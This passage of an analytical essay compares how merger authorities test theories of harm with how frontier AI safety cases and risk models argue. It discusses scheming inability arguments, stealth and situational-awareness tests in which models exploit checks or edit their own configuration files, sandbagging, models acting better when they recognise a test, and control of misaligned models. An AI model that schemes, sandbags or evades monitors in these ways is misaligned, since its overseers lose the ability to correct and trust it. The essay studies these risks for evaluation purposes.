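We can learn little about ordinary practice from a few famous cases. The best broad evidence comes from Duso and colleagues' search of EU merger decisions, introduced in the previous section. They started with 6,897 cases and removed 3,944 that the Commission had handled under a simplified procedure, because those decisions contain very little analysis. When they searched the rest, they reduced words to their base forms so the software would catch variations.

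Like the CMA, the Commission sends harder cases to an in-depth second phase. It can also approve a merger if the companies accept remedies, such as selling part of the business.

| Terms related to | Decisions counted | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Second phase | 75% on average, 1995–2003 | About 35% after 2004, until the mid-2010s |
| Firms raising prices without coordinating | First phase, no remedies | 40–50% before 2004 | Almost all by 2020 |
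| Cutting rivals off from supplies or customers | All | Almost none before 2004 | About 70% by 2020 |
| Innovation | All | 10–15% before 2004 | About 40% after 2004 |
| Companies' claims of efficiencies | Second phase | Almost none before 2004 | About 40% at the peak in 2013 |

The shares depend on the minimum number of mentions required. Duso and colleagues tried several thresholds for some of their measures and found that this changed the levels more than the trends. Word counts can also be misleading. The term "digital" appeared often in the decision on Bayer's takeover of Monsanto because both companies were developing digital tools for farmers. "Killer acquisition", the term for buying a young company to stop it becoming a rival, is prominent in policy debates but did not appear in any of the decisions.

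These figures suggest that authorities often reject theories of harm. By 2020 the Commission was raising concerns about cutting off rivals in about 70 per cent of the sampled decisions, yet it clears the vast majority of mergers outright. But the Commission may raise some of these concerns routinely and dismiss them a paragraph later, and a keyword search can't distinguish that from a serious test. The data also leave out mergers that companies withdrew before a decision, often because they expected to lose. In those cases the theory may have been strong enough to end the deal without any public finding.

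Duso and colleagues also found that the Commission has become more likely to pursue several theories at once, especially in complex cases. This reduces the risk of missing a harm but raises the risk of a false alarm. If each of three independent theories has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly surviving, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one will. Since one surviving theory is enough to block a merger, as in Microsoft's case, an authority that adds theories should be stricter about each.

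### Checking decisions afterwards

The tests described so far compare a theory with the evidence available when the authority decided. Economists can also test it against what happened after the decision, usually by comparing the change in the merging firms' prices with the change in prices of similar products that the merger did not affect. If the merging firms' prices rise by 8 per cent and those of the comparison products by 5 per cent, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the merger, both groups' prices would have changed by the same percentage.

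The US Department of Justice allowed Whirlpool to buy Maytag, another American appliance maker, in 2006, partly because it expected other manufacturers to keep prices in check. In *The Price Effects of a Large Merger of Manufacturers* (2013), Orley Ashenfelter, Daniel Hosken and Matthew Weinberg compared the appliances most affected by the merger with others whose markets it had changed little or not at all. They estimated that prices rose for dishwashers and by relatively large amounts for clothes dryers, but they found no effect for refrigerators or washing machines. A theory that the merger would raise prices was therefore right for some of the companies' products and wrong for others.

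This method works only for mergers that went ahead. The CMA blocked the merger of Sainsbury's and Asda, so nobody can observe the prices the combined company would have charged or check whether the CMA was right. Authorities also clear the mergers that look least harmful, so cleared mergers are not a random sample. A study that found price rises after many cleared mergers would suggest that the authority was too lenient in those cases, but it would not show that the authority's prohibitions were correct.

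Share prices get around part of this problem, because investors react when companies announce a merger, before anyone has blocked it. If a merger will lead to higher prices, competitors may benefit too, since they can raise their own. A rise in competitors' shares is then a sign that investors expect harm to customers. This inference doesn't work for theories like the one in Tetra Laval, because competitors' shares should fall whether the merger shuts them out or makes the merged firm more efficient. Investors may also be wrong.

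Tetra Laval seems to offer a rare but imperfect test of a prohibition, because the Commission approved the purchase in January 2003 after losing in the lower court. By then, Tetra had spent more than a year in a public dispute over whether it would bundle its products. If it never bundled them, the theory could have been wrong, or the scrutiny could have deterred Tetra. A developer that added safeguards to an AI model in response to a warning and then saw no harm would face the same ambiguity.

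### Booking and the theory that survived its numbers

The sharpest current criticism of theories of harm is that some are loose enough to fit any facts. It centres on a deal that the European Commission blocked in September 2023. Booking Holdings, which owns the hotel website Booking.com, had agreed in 2021 to buy the Swedish flight-booking company eTraveli for about €1.63 billion. Duso and colleagues describe the Commission's argument against the deal as the first fully developed "ecosystem" theory of harm, in which a company strengthens its hold on customers by assembling a set of connected services.

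A traveller often books a flight before a hotel, so a company that sells the flight can offer a room at the right moment. Booking already held between 60 and 70 per cent of the European market for hotel bookings through online travel agencies. More flight customers would bring it more hotel customers, making its site more valuable to hotels. More hotels would then join, and the wider choice would attract still more customers. Rivals without a large flight business would find it harder to catch up.

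The Commission's theory of harm in Booking reverses the direction of leveraging in Tetra Laval. Tetra was strong in cartons and might have used that strength to become dominant in bottling machines. Booking was not dominant in flights, but the Commission thought it would use flights to reinforce its dominance in hotels. Schrepel (2026), in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm*, searched 1,015 judgments of the EU courts, 155 of them about mergers, and found no earlier merger case in which leveraging ran in this direction.

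Booking challenged the prohibition, but the General Court (2026), the successor to the Court of First Instance, upheld it on 9 September 2026. It did so despite finding errors in the Commission's calculation of how much market share Booking would gain. The corrected gain might be only a few tenths of a percentage point, whereas the Commission's own estimate was reportedly 3 to 4 per cent, according to the law firm Weil (2026). The judges also held that the Commission had not shown that hotels would move more of their rooms to Booking, leave other agencies or pay higher commissions.

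A theory that predicted a measurable loss of competition would have been hard to sustain at this point. But the General Court held that EU law allows a theory in which the merger preserves an already low level of competition instead of reducing it further. The court relied on two circumstances. First, the market had strong network effects (each new user makes a service more attractive to others) and a wide gap between Booking and its rivals, so even a small gain could matter. Second, the merger would give Booking the lead in flights, one of the few ways of finding hotel customers that it did not yet dominate, and create a combination that rivals would struggle to copy.

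Schrepel objects that both circumstances describe the market and the sales channel, not the size of the gain. This is the most serious problem with the judgment. Network effects and a wide gap between competitors existed before the merger, so they cannot by themselves show that the merger would make a difference. If an authority need not show that the change is large, it is hard to say what evidence about the change would defeat its case. Outsiders can't check the estimates, because the public version of the judgment replaces each of the Commission's figures with a range of zero to five per cent.

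Booking made a related argument in court. Its lawyers said that the Commission had abandoned the "discipline" of the usual foreclosure test and punished the company for offering an attractive one-stop shop, according to ION Analytics' *Booking tells EU court Etraveli prohibition punishes ‘efficiencies’*. They also said that every other authority to review the deal had cleared it. Weil notes that one of these, the CMA, considered similar ecosystem concerns and approved the deal unconditionally after a first-phase review. The Commission and the CMA therefore examined much the same theory and reached opposite conclusions. They were applying different laws to different territories, so this does not prove that either was wrong, but it suggests that applying the theory depends heavily on judgement.

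The Commission replied that its approach had to evolve to deal with companies that entrench their position. The General Court accepted this, observing that the Commission had no experience of such concerns when it wrote its guidelines for these mergers in 2008. The court also held that the Commission may rely on qualitative evidence without figures if it is cogent, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. That is close to the standard in Tetra Laval, so the difference in outcome may be due more to Tetra Laval's longer causal chain. The Commission had to predict that Tetra would put pressure on its customers, possibly illegally, whereas selling hotel rooms to flight customers was Booking's declared strategy.

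The theory can therefore be refuted. Evidence that travellers choose hotels without regard to where they bought their flight would count against it, as would evidence that rivals could easily win flight customers of their own. The Commission's draft merger guidelines would recognise entrenchment as a theory of harm in its own right. Weil argues that the final version should set a stricter test, requiring all three of strong network effects, a wide gap between the leader and its rivals, and a scarce sales channel, so that a company could defeat the theory by disproving any one of them.

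On 18 November, Booking announced that it would appeal the ruling, according to the Albanian news site 24 ore (*Booking do të apelojë vendimin e gjykatës së BE-së*, 2026). Booking argues that the purchase would have increased competition in flight bookings and that authorities should give more weight to such benefits (Nieuws.nl, *Booking vecht verbod op overname Etraveli opnieuw aan*, 2026). The General Court had already found the claimed benefits too small to offset the harm. The Court of Justice can hear appeals only on points of law, so it could rule out a theory of harm based on preserving weak competition, but it will not re-estimate Booking's market share.

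Few companies appeal a prohibition. ION Analytics points out that even a company that wins its appeal has usually lost the deal by the time of the judgment, and that compensation is hard to get. Courts therefore never review many prohibitions, and the case for the theories of harm behind them rests on the authority's own assessment.

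## How does a frontier AI safety case argue, and what would refute it?

Booking could contest the theory of harm against it in court, but a critic of an AI safety case usually has only the published argument. Whether the critic can refute it therefore depends heavily on whether its claims are specific enough to be shown false.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, such as a maximum yearly probability of a disaster. The evidence includes test results and expert judgements, and the arguments explain why this evidence shows the system meets the objectives. The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds.

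In the illustrative case, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff. The developer allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and must write a new case once improvements exceed that allowance. These details help a critic show when the case no longer applies. For example, the model would be outside the case's scope if the monitoring assistant broke down for a month.

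To meet this standard, a developer has to justify its safety policy, not just show that it followed the policy. It could, for instance, explain why a model below the policy's thresholds for dangerous abilities is safe enough to release.

Authors often draw the argument as a tree. In the claims, arguments and evidence notation, each claim is a statement that is either true or false. Beneath it is an argument for why certain narrower claims or pieces of evidence are enough to support it. For the chemical plant's claim that nobody can overfill a tank, the evidence might be 200 tests in which the sensor closed the valve. The argument then has to justify applying results from new sensors in mild weather to ten-year-old sensors in winter. A critic can accept every test record and still dispute that step.

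Some AI safety cases leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise one that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Without an argument in between, readers can't see what the developer is assuming about the evidence.

### Inability arguments

*Safety Cases*, which Joshua Clymer and three co-authors published in March 2024, sorted the arguments that developers might use into four kinds:

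- inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting
- control: the model could not cause one given the measures that restrict it
- trustworthiness: the model could cause one but reliably behaves as its developers intend
- deference: credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe

Clymer and his co-authors expected developers to move down this list as models became more powerful.

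An inability argument is attractive because it assumes nothing about the model's aims. It does assume a good deal about testing. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't shut down a hospital's computer network. Following the standard structure in *Safety Cases*, it would have to establish that:

1. a red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, has found ways in which people or the model itself might shut the network down
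2. the red team has designed substitute tasks that any model capable of those attacks could complete
3. the model fails these tasks even after the developer has trained it to do them
4. this training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has
5. the model will remain incapable for as long as it is in use
6. the red team is good enough at finding attacks, compared with real attackers

Observations could count against each of these claims. If the model failed the tasks but broke into a replica of a hospital network, the tasks would be poor substitutes. If new software let the same model pass the tasks, the developer would not have brought out its full ability. Clymer and his co-authors thought the red team's skill could be especially hard to justify, because testers are unlikely to think of every strategy.

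If the tasks are good substitutes for the attacks, a model that fails them can't carry out the attacks. If the model passes, the developer can no longer use the inability argument, but passing doesn't show that the model can carry out the attacks.

Repeated failure also does not prove that a model cannot complete a task. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it will fail 50 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Fifty straight failures are strong evidence only against success rates of about 6 per cent or more. Millions of people may use a released model, so a much lower success rate could still matter.

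### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the argument in detail. The top claim was that the model, when used inside the company, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning it had aims that its developers did not intend.

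DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment, such as which files control the software and who checks the work.

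| Claim | DeepMind's support | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in internal use | The four claims below | The model causes severe harm there |
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | A comparison with the oversight of employees | A person or AI system with modest stealth deliberately causes severe harm under normal oversight |
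| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | Research papers, cited as expert consensus | An AI system without this awareness causes severe harm because its prompt and tools supply everything it needs |
| The model lacks that level of stealth | Five stealth tests | The model hides sabotage from expert overseers in a realistic trial |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness | Eleven awareness tests | The model uses facts about its deployment to gain extra access in a setting unlike the tests |

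The top claim is the hardest to check because DeepMind set no threshold for severe harm. Two people could agree about what had happened and still disagree about whether the claim had failed. The claim is also broader than its supporting argument, which covers only harm through scheming.

If severe harm requires great stealth and the model lacks it, the model cannot cause severe harm, however aware it is. The same argument works for awareness, however stealthy the model is. Either argument is sufficient, so a critic has to refute both. The CrowdStrike outage, for example, is evidence against the premise that severe harm requires great stealth, but not against the premise that it requires great awareness.

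Two routes are much safer than one only if they would fail for different reasons. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 per cent. But a model might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and this could invalidate both sets of tests at once. If sandbagging were the main way for either route to fail, the chance of both failing would be close to 10 per cent.

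DeepMind supported the stealth premise mostly by analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind relied partly on a paper by Ngo and colleagues for the awareness premise. That paper also discusses failures that don't require situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its developers score it, although these failures are not necessarily severe.

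The tests put the model in artificial situations. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two of them. In a stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent and must resolve as many tickets as possible. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the model needs to work out how to exploit the checks. In an awareness test, the model must give a long answer, but its own configuration file limits the length of its output. It can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing the file.

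DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed worse than people on the stealth tests, but in one of them, a test of decision sabotage, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time. In the awareness tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably discover and remove the hidden constraints. However, nine of the eleven awareness tests require the model to realise that it must change a configuration file, so a single gap in its skills could explain failure on all nine.

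DeepMind's researchers acknowledged many weaknesses. Several concern the comparison with employees. A model may work faster than people, have more opportunities to cause harm, or write code that its reviewers can't follow. The company may also oversee models less closely than staff, because there is too much AI-written code to check or checking is expensive. Other weaknesses concern the tests. The tasks may be too hard or too specific, the model may be sandbagging, and better software around it may raise its scores. The researchers had only a few human scores for comparison and called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

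For the stealth route, the weaknesses in the comparison with employees are more damaging than the others. If a model can cause severe harm through the speed or volume of its work, it may not need top human-level stealth, and its scores on the stealth tests become much less relevant. DeepMind nevertheless expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months. It did not estimate the risk that these weaknesses left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

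### The argument in late 2026

Google used similar reasoning for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2025 it reported that the model had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven awareness challenges. Outside testers had found a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but Google's experts considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. They therefore used the inability argument to discount a worrying result, although Google still called this approach exploratory and had set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

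Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe AI risks, applies the inability argument as a general rule. Google treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the policy's capability levels, because such a model should lack the abilities that serious harm requires. One of these levels combines situational awareness with enough stealth to get around "basic oversight mechanisms". This bar is lower than the top human-level stealth in DeepMind's 2025 argument, so a model could reach it while that argument still held.

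Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk from misalignment. It may consider the model's tendencies and the company's defences as well as what the model can do. However, the policy requires a safety case only at higher, "critical" levels, so a model could become stealthy and aware in this sense without anyone having to write one.

An assessment of this kind would draw on arguments from control and trustworthiness, much as Clymer and his co-authors expected. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about the company's model from October 2026, has a section on AI control that covers monitoring and prevention. Evidence of trustworthiness might come from tests that tempt a model to sabotage its monitors. A model that doesn't sabotage them may still be able to, so a good result would be little evidence of inability.

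The 2025 case can't fill the gap, because it covered only successors from the next four months. An inability argument for a model from late 2026 would need new tests. It would also be harder to sustain, because developers are trying to make models better at planning and navigating a working environment. These skills are useful to users, but they also contribute to stealth and situational awareness.

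Evidence of trustworthiness can mislead because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when the simulation used a red-teaming auditor. The models sometimes recognised a scenario as a test, which typically led them to act more safely. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of all tests, recognises half of them as tests and always behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in 4 per cent of the tests it mistakes for real situations, and this rate is the better guide to how it would behave in similar situations outside the laboratory.

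### How a safety case records doubt

Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021, includes a systematic way to record reasons for doubting a safety case, called defeaters. Some defeaters contradict a claim. For example, if an AI system caused severe harm without much stealth, the stealth premise would be false. Others show that the evidence for a claim doesn't support it. If there were signs that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sandbagging, its low scores would no longer be a good reason to think it wasn't stealthy, though the signs wouldn't prove that it was.

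The reviewer attaches each defeater to the claim it threatens, and the author has to respond. For example, one weakness DeepMind acknowledged is that people may oversee AI systems less closely than they oversee human staff. The author could answer with evidence that the oversight is at least as strong, or limit the claim, and therefore the case, to settings with specified oversight. If neither response works, some doubt remains, and the author has to assess the risk and persuade the decision-maker to accept it.

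The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides the method into a positive view of the case, a negative view, and a view of the remaining risk and confidence. DeepMind's case contained a positive view and part of a negative one, but no assessment of the remaining risk.

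In Assurance 2.0, reviewers also judge how much a test result supports a claim by comparing how likely the result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a model without much stealth would fail a test 95 per cent of the time. A stealthy model might still fail it 50 per cent of the time, because it was sandbagging or had trouble with the software. A failure is then only 1.9 times as likely if the model lacks stealth. It should raise a reviewer's confidence that the model lacks stealth from 50 per cent to about 66 per cent, well short of DeepMind's "almost certainly". The outside reviewers of the case used this approach but did not publish figures like these, because they thought the estimates would be too subjective.

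### Bias in the search for evidence

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to show that a plant is safe may choose tests the plant will probably pass and stop once the document looks convincing. Leveson recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe. Clymer and his co-authors similarly proposed that a reviewer consider a risk case alongside the developer's safety case.

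Defeaters are a partial answer to Leveson, because they make looking for problems part of the author's job. DeepMind's researchers listed serious objections to their own premises. But they also decided that the case would hold despite those objections, and bias could do the most damage in that decision. An outside reviewer can challenge it, given enough information and time.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects more generally that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that the author of a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. They see his objection as a version of an old worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving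 a decision without scrutiny.

This reply defends safety cases as safety engineers think people should write them. It is less reassuring about what a developer would write under pressure to release a model. But collecting evidence doesn't remove the need for argument, because someone still has to decide whether cheating at customer support has any bearing on sabotaging research. A developer could partly meet both objections by writing down, before it runs the tests, which results would make it abandon its claim. A bad result would then be harder to explain away.

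Barrett and colleagues are concerned that the people who approve a release may not understand its safety argument. Developers increasingly use AI to produce documents, which can look coherent even if nobody at the company understands the argument. Under their proposal, decision-makers would have to show that they can explain the argument, make predictions from it and challenge it, and list what they do not understand. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests for this but have not yet checked whether they work.

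### Safety before and after testing

Feakins and colleagues also criticize AI safety cases for starting too late. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers identified hazards early and made design decisions that reduced them, and because monitoring continues until the engine leaves service, not merely because it passed a test of what happens when it hits a bird. AI developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found no serious problem.

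Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards first, then assess, control and monitor the risk from each and set an acceptable level. This might lead a developer to change its training methods so that a model learns less about making biological weapons. It might also lead managers to reconsider a design that performs better but hides the model's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues disagree with a paper by Hilton and colleagues that, on their reading, treats arguments about a company's culture as relevant only to low-capability systems. They argue that a safe organisation matters more when the system is more capable.

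They also point out that supporters justify AI safety cases partly by citing the use of safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That justification is weak if AI developers leave out the methods those industries rely on.

Tests of a finished model can mislead someone who does not know how the developer trained it. Suppose a developer accidentally penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model might learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them, and someone who read only the finished model's reasoning might conclude that it had become more trustworthy. The training records would give them a reason to check. Google published some such information about Gemini 3 Pro, reporting that its training rewards did not depend on the written reasoning, apart from length penalties and some minor exceptions.

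The criticism is too sweeping in places. The procedure in *Safety Cases* adapts failure modes and effects analysis, an established form of hazard analysis, and one of its first steps is to specify unacceptable outcomes. Clymer and his co-authors focused on deployment but noted that developers could adapt the procedure to decisions about training. Google also allows for changes to a safety case after a model's release, for example in response to an incident.

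Aircraft engineers can usually predict how a design change will affect the risk of failure, but AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Records of careful development therefore provide less assurance about an AI model than about an engine, and the developer has to rely more on tests of the finished model. This is a reason to be less confident in the safety case as a whole, but not to leave the records out.

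DeepMind could have made its safety case more useful over the model's life by replacing the four-month limit with measurable conditions. For example, the case could have expired when Google gave the model long-term memory, new tools or permission to change another team's code. Staff could then have checked whether the argument still applied to the system they were using.

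## How do AI threat models connect a model to a harm?

A threat model traces the steps from something an AI model can do to the people it might hurt, which a safety case does not. That makes threat models the closest thing in AI practice to theories of harm. Threat models vary greatly in how many of these steps they describe, which affects how easily a critic could show that the harm could not happen that way.

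### Threat models, risk pathways and risk models

Suppose the worry is that criminals will use an AI model to extort money from companies. A simple threat model identifies the criminals, the victims and the general method of locking a company's files and demanding a ransom. A risk pathway adds the order of events, in which the criminals get into the company's network, reach files it cannot do without, and persuade it to pay. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for example by showing that most companies keep copies of their files and refuse to pay.

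Chin first describes a risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and how far it reaches, and then traces the pathway of steps that leads to the harm. This can show which steps the harm depends on, but not how often to expect it.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers turn a pathway into a risk model by attaching numbers to its steps. Developers' safety policies mostly set thresholds for what an AI model can do. A capability is the source of a risk, but the harm also depends on who wants to use it, against whom, and what defences they meet. A threshold for one capability can also miss a dangerous combination. For example, skill at writing convincing messages and skill at finding weak points in a network might each be tolerable alone, but not in the same AI model.

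A regulator can also use numbers to limit the risk itself. In the United States, aviation rules require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely happen less than once per billion flight hours. An engineer can check a design against that limit, but couldn't if the rule only said that such failures must be rare.

### Building a risk model of cyber attacks

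The method has six steps:

1. choose a set of scenarios that represents the risk
2. break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate
3. estimate those quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI
4. choose measurable indicators of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores
5. ask experts how each quantity would change with AI models at different levels of the indicator
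6. combine the estimates into a range of possible harm

Murray and colleagues developed it by modelling cyber attacks. They describe each scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack, using existing classifications. These give 560 combinations, far too many to model. They remove unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence ministry, and favour those that resemble past attacks. They also include scenarios in which AI would help attackers do something better, more often, or do something new.

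For deliberate misuse, the yearly harm in a scenario is the product of four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The third factor is itself a product, because an attempt succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds. Here is how the ransom scenario might look with invented figures.

| | Without AI | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
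| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then reaching vital files | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that the company then pays | 25% | 25% |
| Successful attacks a year | 50 | 112.5 |
| Damage per success | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Yearly damage | £10 million | £22.5 million |

The AI model more than doubles the damage, although no other figure rises by more than half. The table can also help the developer choose safeguards. If the developer prevented the extra attempts but not the higher success rate, yearly damage would fall to £15 million.

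Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of an AI model's abilities, but Murray and colleagues warn that using them can make the total less accurate. An expert who directly estimates how often such groups get paid will draw on everything they know about ransoms, including groups that threaten to publish files instead of locking them. The three steps in the table leave out that route to payment. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps, and the combined figure would then not describe any attack that could really happen.

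The "without AI" column comes from historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and at least one specialist reviews each scenario. Murray and colleagues tested one of these reviewers by secretly altering three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is a sensible check that a reviewer is paying attention, but it involved only one person and three figures, and it can't show that the other nine were right.

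### From benchmark scores to harm

Nobody can directly observe how much a new AI model would help a criminal group, so Murray and colleagues need indirect evidence. Uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the AI model, would be the most informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date. Incident reports are too scarce. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that developers can run cheaply on every new AI model.

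The risk modellers require a benchmark to be relevant to the step in question, accepted by researchers, and hard enough that the best AI models still score well below the maximum. Once every AI model can solve nearly all the tasks, the scores no longer distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. The modellers then need a harder benchmark and a new round of expert estimates.

They rank the tasks by difficulty and choose about five of increasing difficulty for each quantity in the risk model. For each task, experts answer a question such as "If this were the hardest task an AI model could solve, how likely would a criminal group with full access to the model be to complete this step?" A model can "solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. If the experts say 45 per cent for the third task and 55 per cent for the fifth, interpolation gives about 50 per cent for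 a model that can solve the fourth but not the fifth.

Each expert first answers alone. The group then discusses the answers, and the experts may revise theirs before the researchers combine them. For each quantity, experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the resulting distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible damage. Because few people know both AI and the relevant field well, Murray and colleagues also explore using language models to supplement human experts, after comparing the answers of the two.

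The final result is meant to support statements such as "if an AI model scores above this level, we can be 90 per cent confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion". A companion paper gives the estimates for cyber attacks. The benchmark score is measured, but experts judge how much damage it implies. The 90 per cent confidence covers only uncertainty within the risk model, so if the modellers left out an important type of attack, the true damage could lie well outside the estimated range.

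### Can anyone show that the estimates are wrong?

Murray and colleagues argue that qualitative predictions are much harder to falsify than quantitative ones. Someone who predicts that AI will "significantly" increase cyber crime can claim to have been right after almost any increase. If a risk model instead predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures barely change, the modelers have an obvious reason to review it.

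This argument is strongest for large effects on frequent harms. Recorded damage also changes when companies improve their defences or report more attacks, so a tenfold rise would stand out but a 10 per cent rise might not. For rare catastrophes, even perfect records would do little to show which risk estimate is right. Suppose one risk model puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 a year and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. Ten years without a disaster would have a probability of about 90 per cent under the first model and 99 per cent under the second. That record would only slightly favour the second model, so critics would have to test the separate steps instead.

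A claim can be falsifiable without a number. "No company with working copies of its files pays a ransom" is qualitative, and a single payment by such a company would refute it. Numbers help because an author who gives one has to rule something out, but careful wording can also do this.

Murray and colleagues say that extensive use in cyber offence has validated their method. They also acknowledge that there is little data on harm AI has caused, which makes it hard to check risk models against events. Repeated use shows that people can carry out the method, but showing that its results are accurate would require comparing them with later harm.

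*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to identify what holds the field back. Engineers have broken complex accidents into steps and given each step a probability since at least 1975, when a large study did this for American nuclear reactors. The approach relies on people identifying most kinds of failure in advance. It fits a reactor, which has known parts and a limited range of operation, better than a general-purpose AI model, which people use for almost anything and whose mistakes can look like good answers. Established cybersecurity methods have a different weakness, because their designers had human attackers with fairly stable abilities in mind.

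Dependence between the steps is another difficulty. If experts share a mistaken belief about how useful AI is, they may overestimate every step. Three probabilities that are each 1.5 times too high make the final figure about 3.4 times too high (1.5³), whereas unrelated errors would partly cancel out. Jackson and colleagues see some promise in Bayesian networks, diagrams that represent how the probability of one event depends on others and that can be updated with new evidence. But a large network needs many more estimates, and experts find it hard to give reliable ones.

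Jackson and colleagues distinguish problems caused by missing data from those caused by conceptual disagreement or poor coordination between institutions. More testing would mainly help with the first kind. They think progress will also require independent evaluation, disclosure that gives some readers more detail than others, and institutions that keep risk models up to date. Competition authorities already do versions of all three. For example, the CMA let some of Microsoft's outside advisers see its confidential findings.

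### Company policies and the European code

Developers commit to much less than this in their published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

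In the assessment, risk modelling means working out how a risk would turn into harm. It is one of three parts of the "risk identification" category, along with classifying known risks and looking for unknown ones. The median score for the category was 16 per cent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 47 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide to risk modelling, because most developers scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, which lowers the category score.

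Stelling and colleagues also want companies to use risk modelling to justify their thresholds. A company should be able to explain why the remaining risk is below the maximum it will accept when a model has a certain capability and its safeguards have a certain strength. Few could do so from their policies, because all twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining that maximum. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

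The assessment covers what companies promise in writing, and they may do more or less in practice. Staff at the research organisation SaferAI wrote both the assessment and the quantitative method, so low scores partly reflect how far companies are from an approach that SaferAI favours. The finding about vague thresholds is easier to accept, since anyone can check the policies for a measurable limit.

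Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. Signatories agree to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify and use them to model how the risk could lead to harm. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The modelling must use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these and that experts disagree on what they are. A regulator could more easily object to a developer that wrote no scenarios than show that a developer's risk model wasn't good enough.

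California's law SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish their own safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of those policies. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. This could discourage companies from committing to a specific risk model, since a company with a vague policy may be safer from fines.

### Anthropic's eight pathways

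Anthropic's threat models for misalignment are among the most detailed that any developer has published. They describe how a misaligned model with access to important systems inside an organisation might tamper with those systems, or with the organisation's decisions, and make a later catastrophe more likely. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers eight pathways by which this could happen. The right-hand column of the table suggests a finding that would count strongly against each pathway. These are not Anthropic's own tests.

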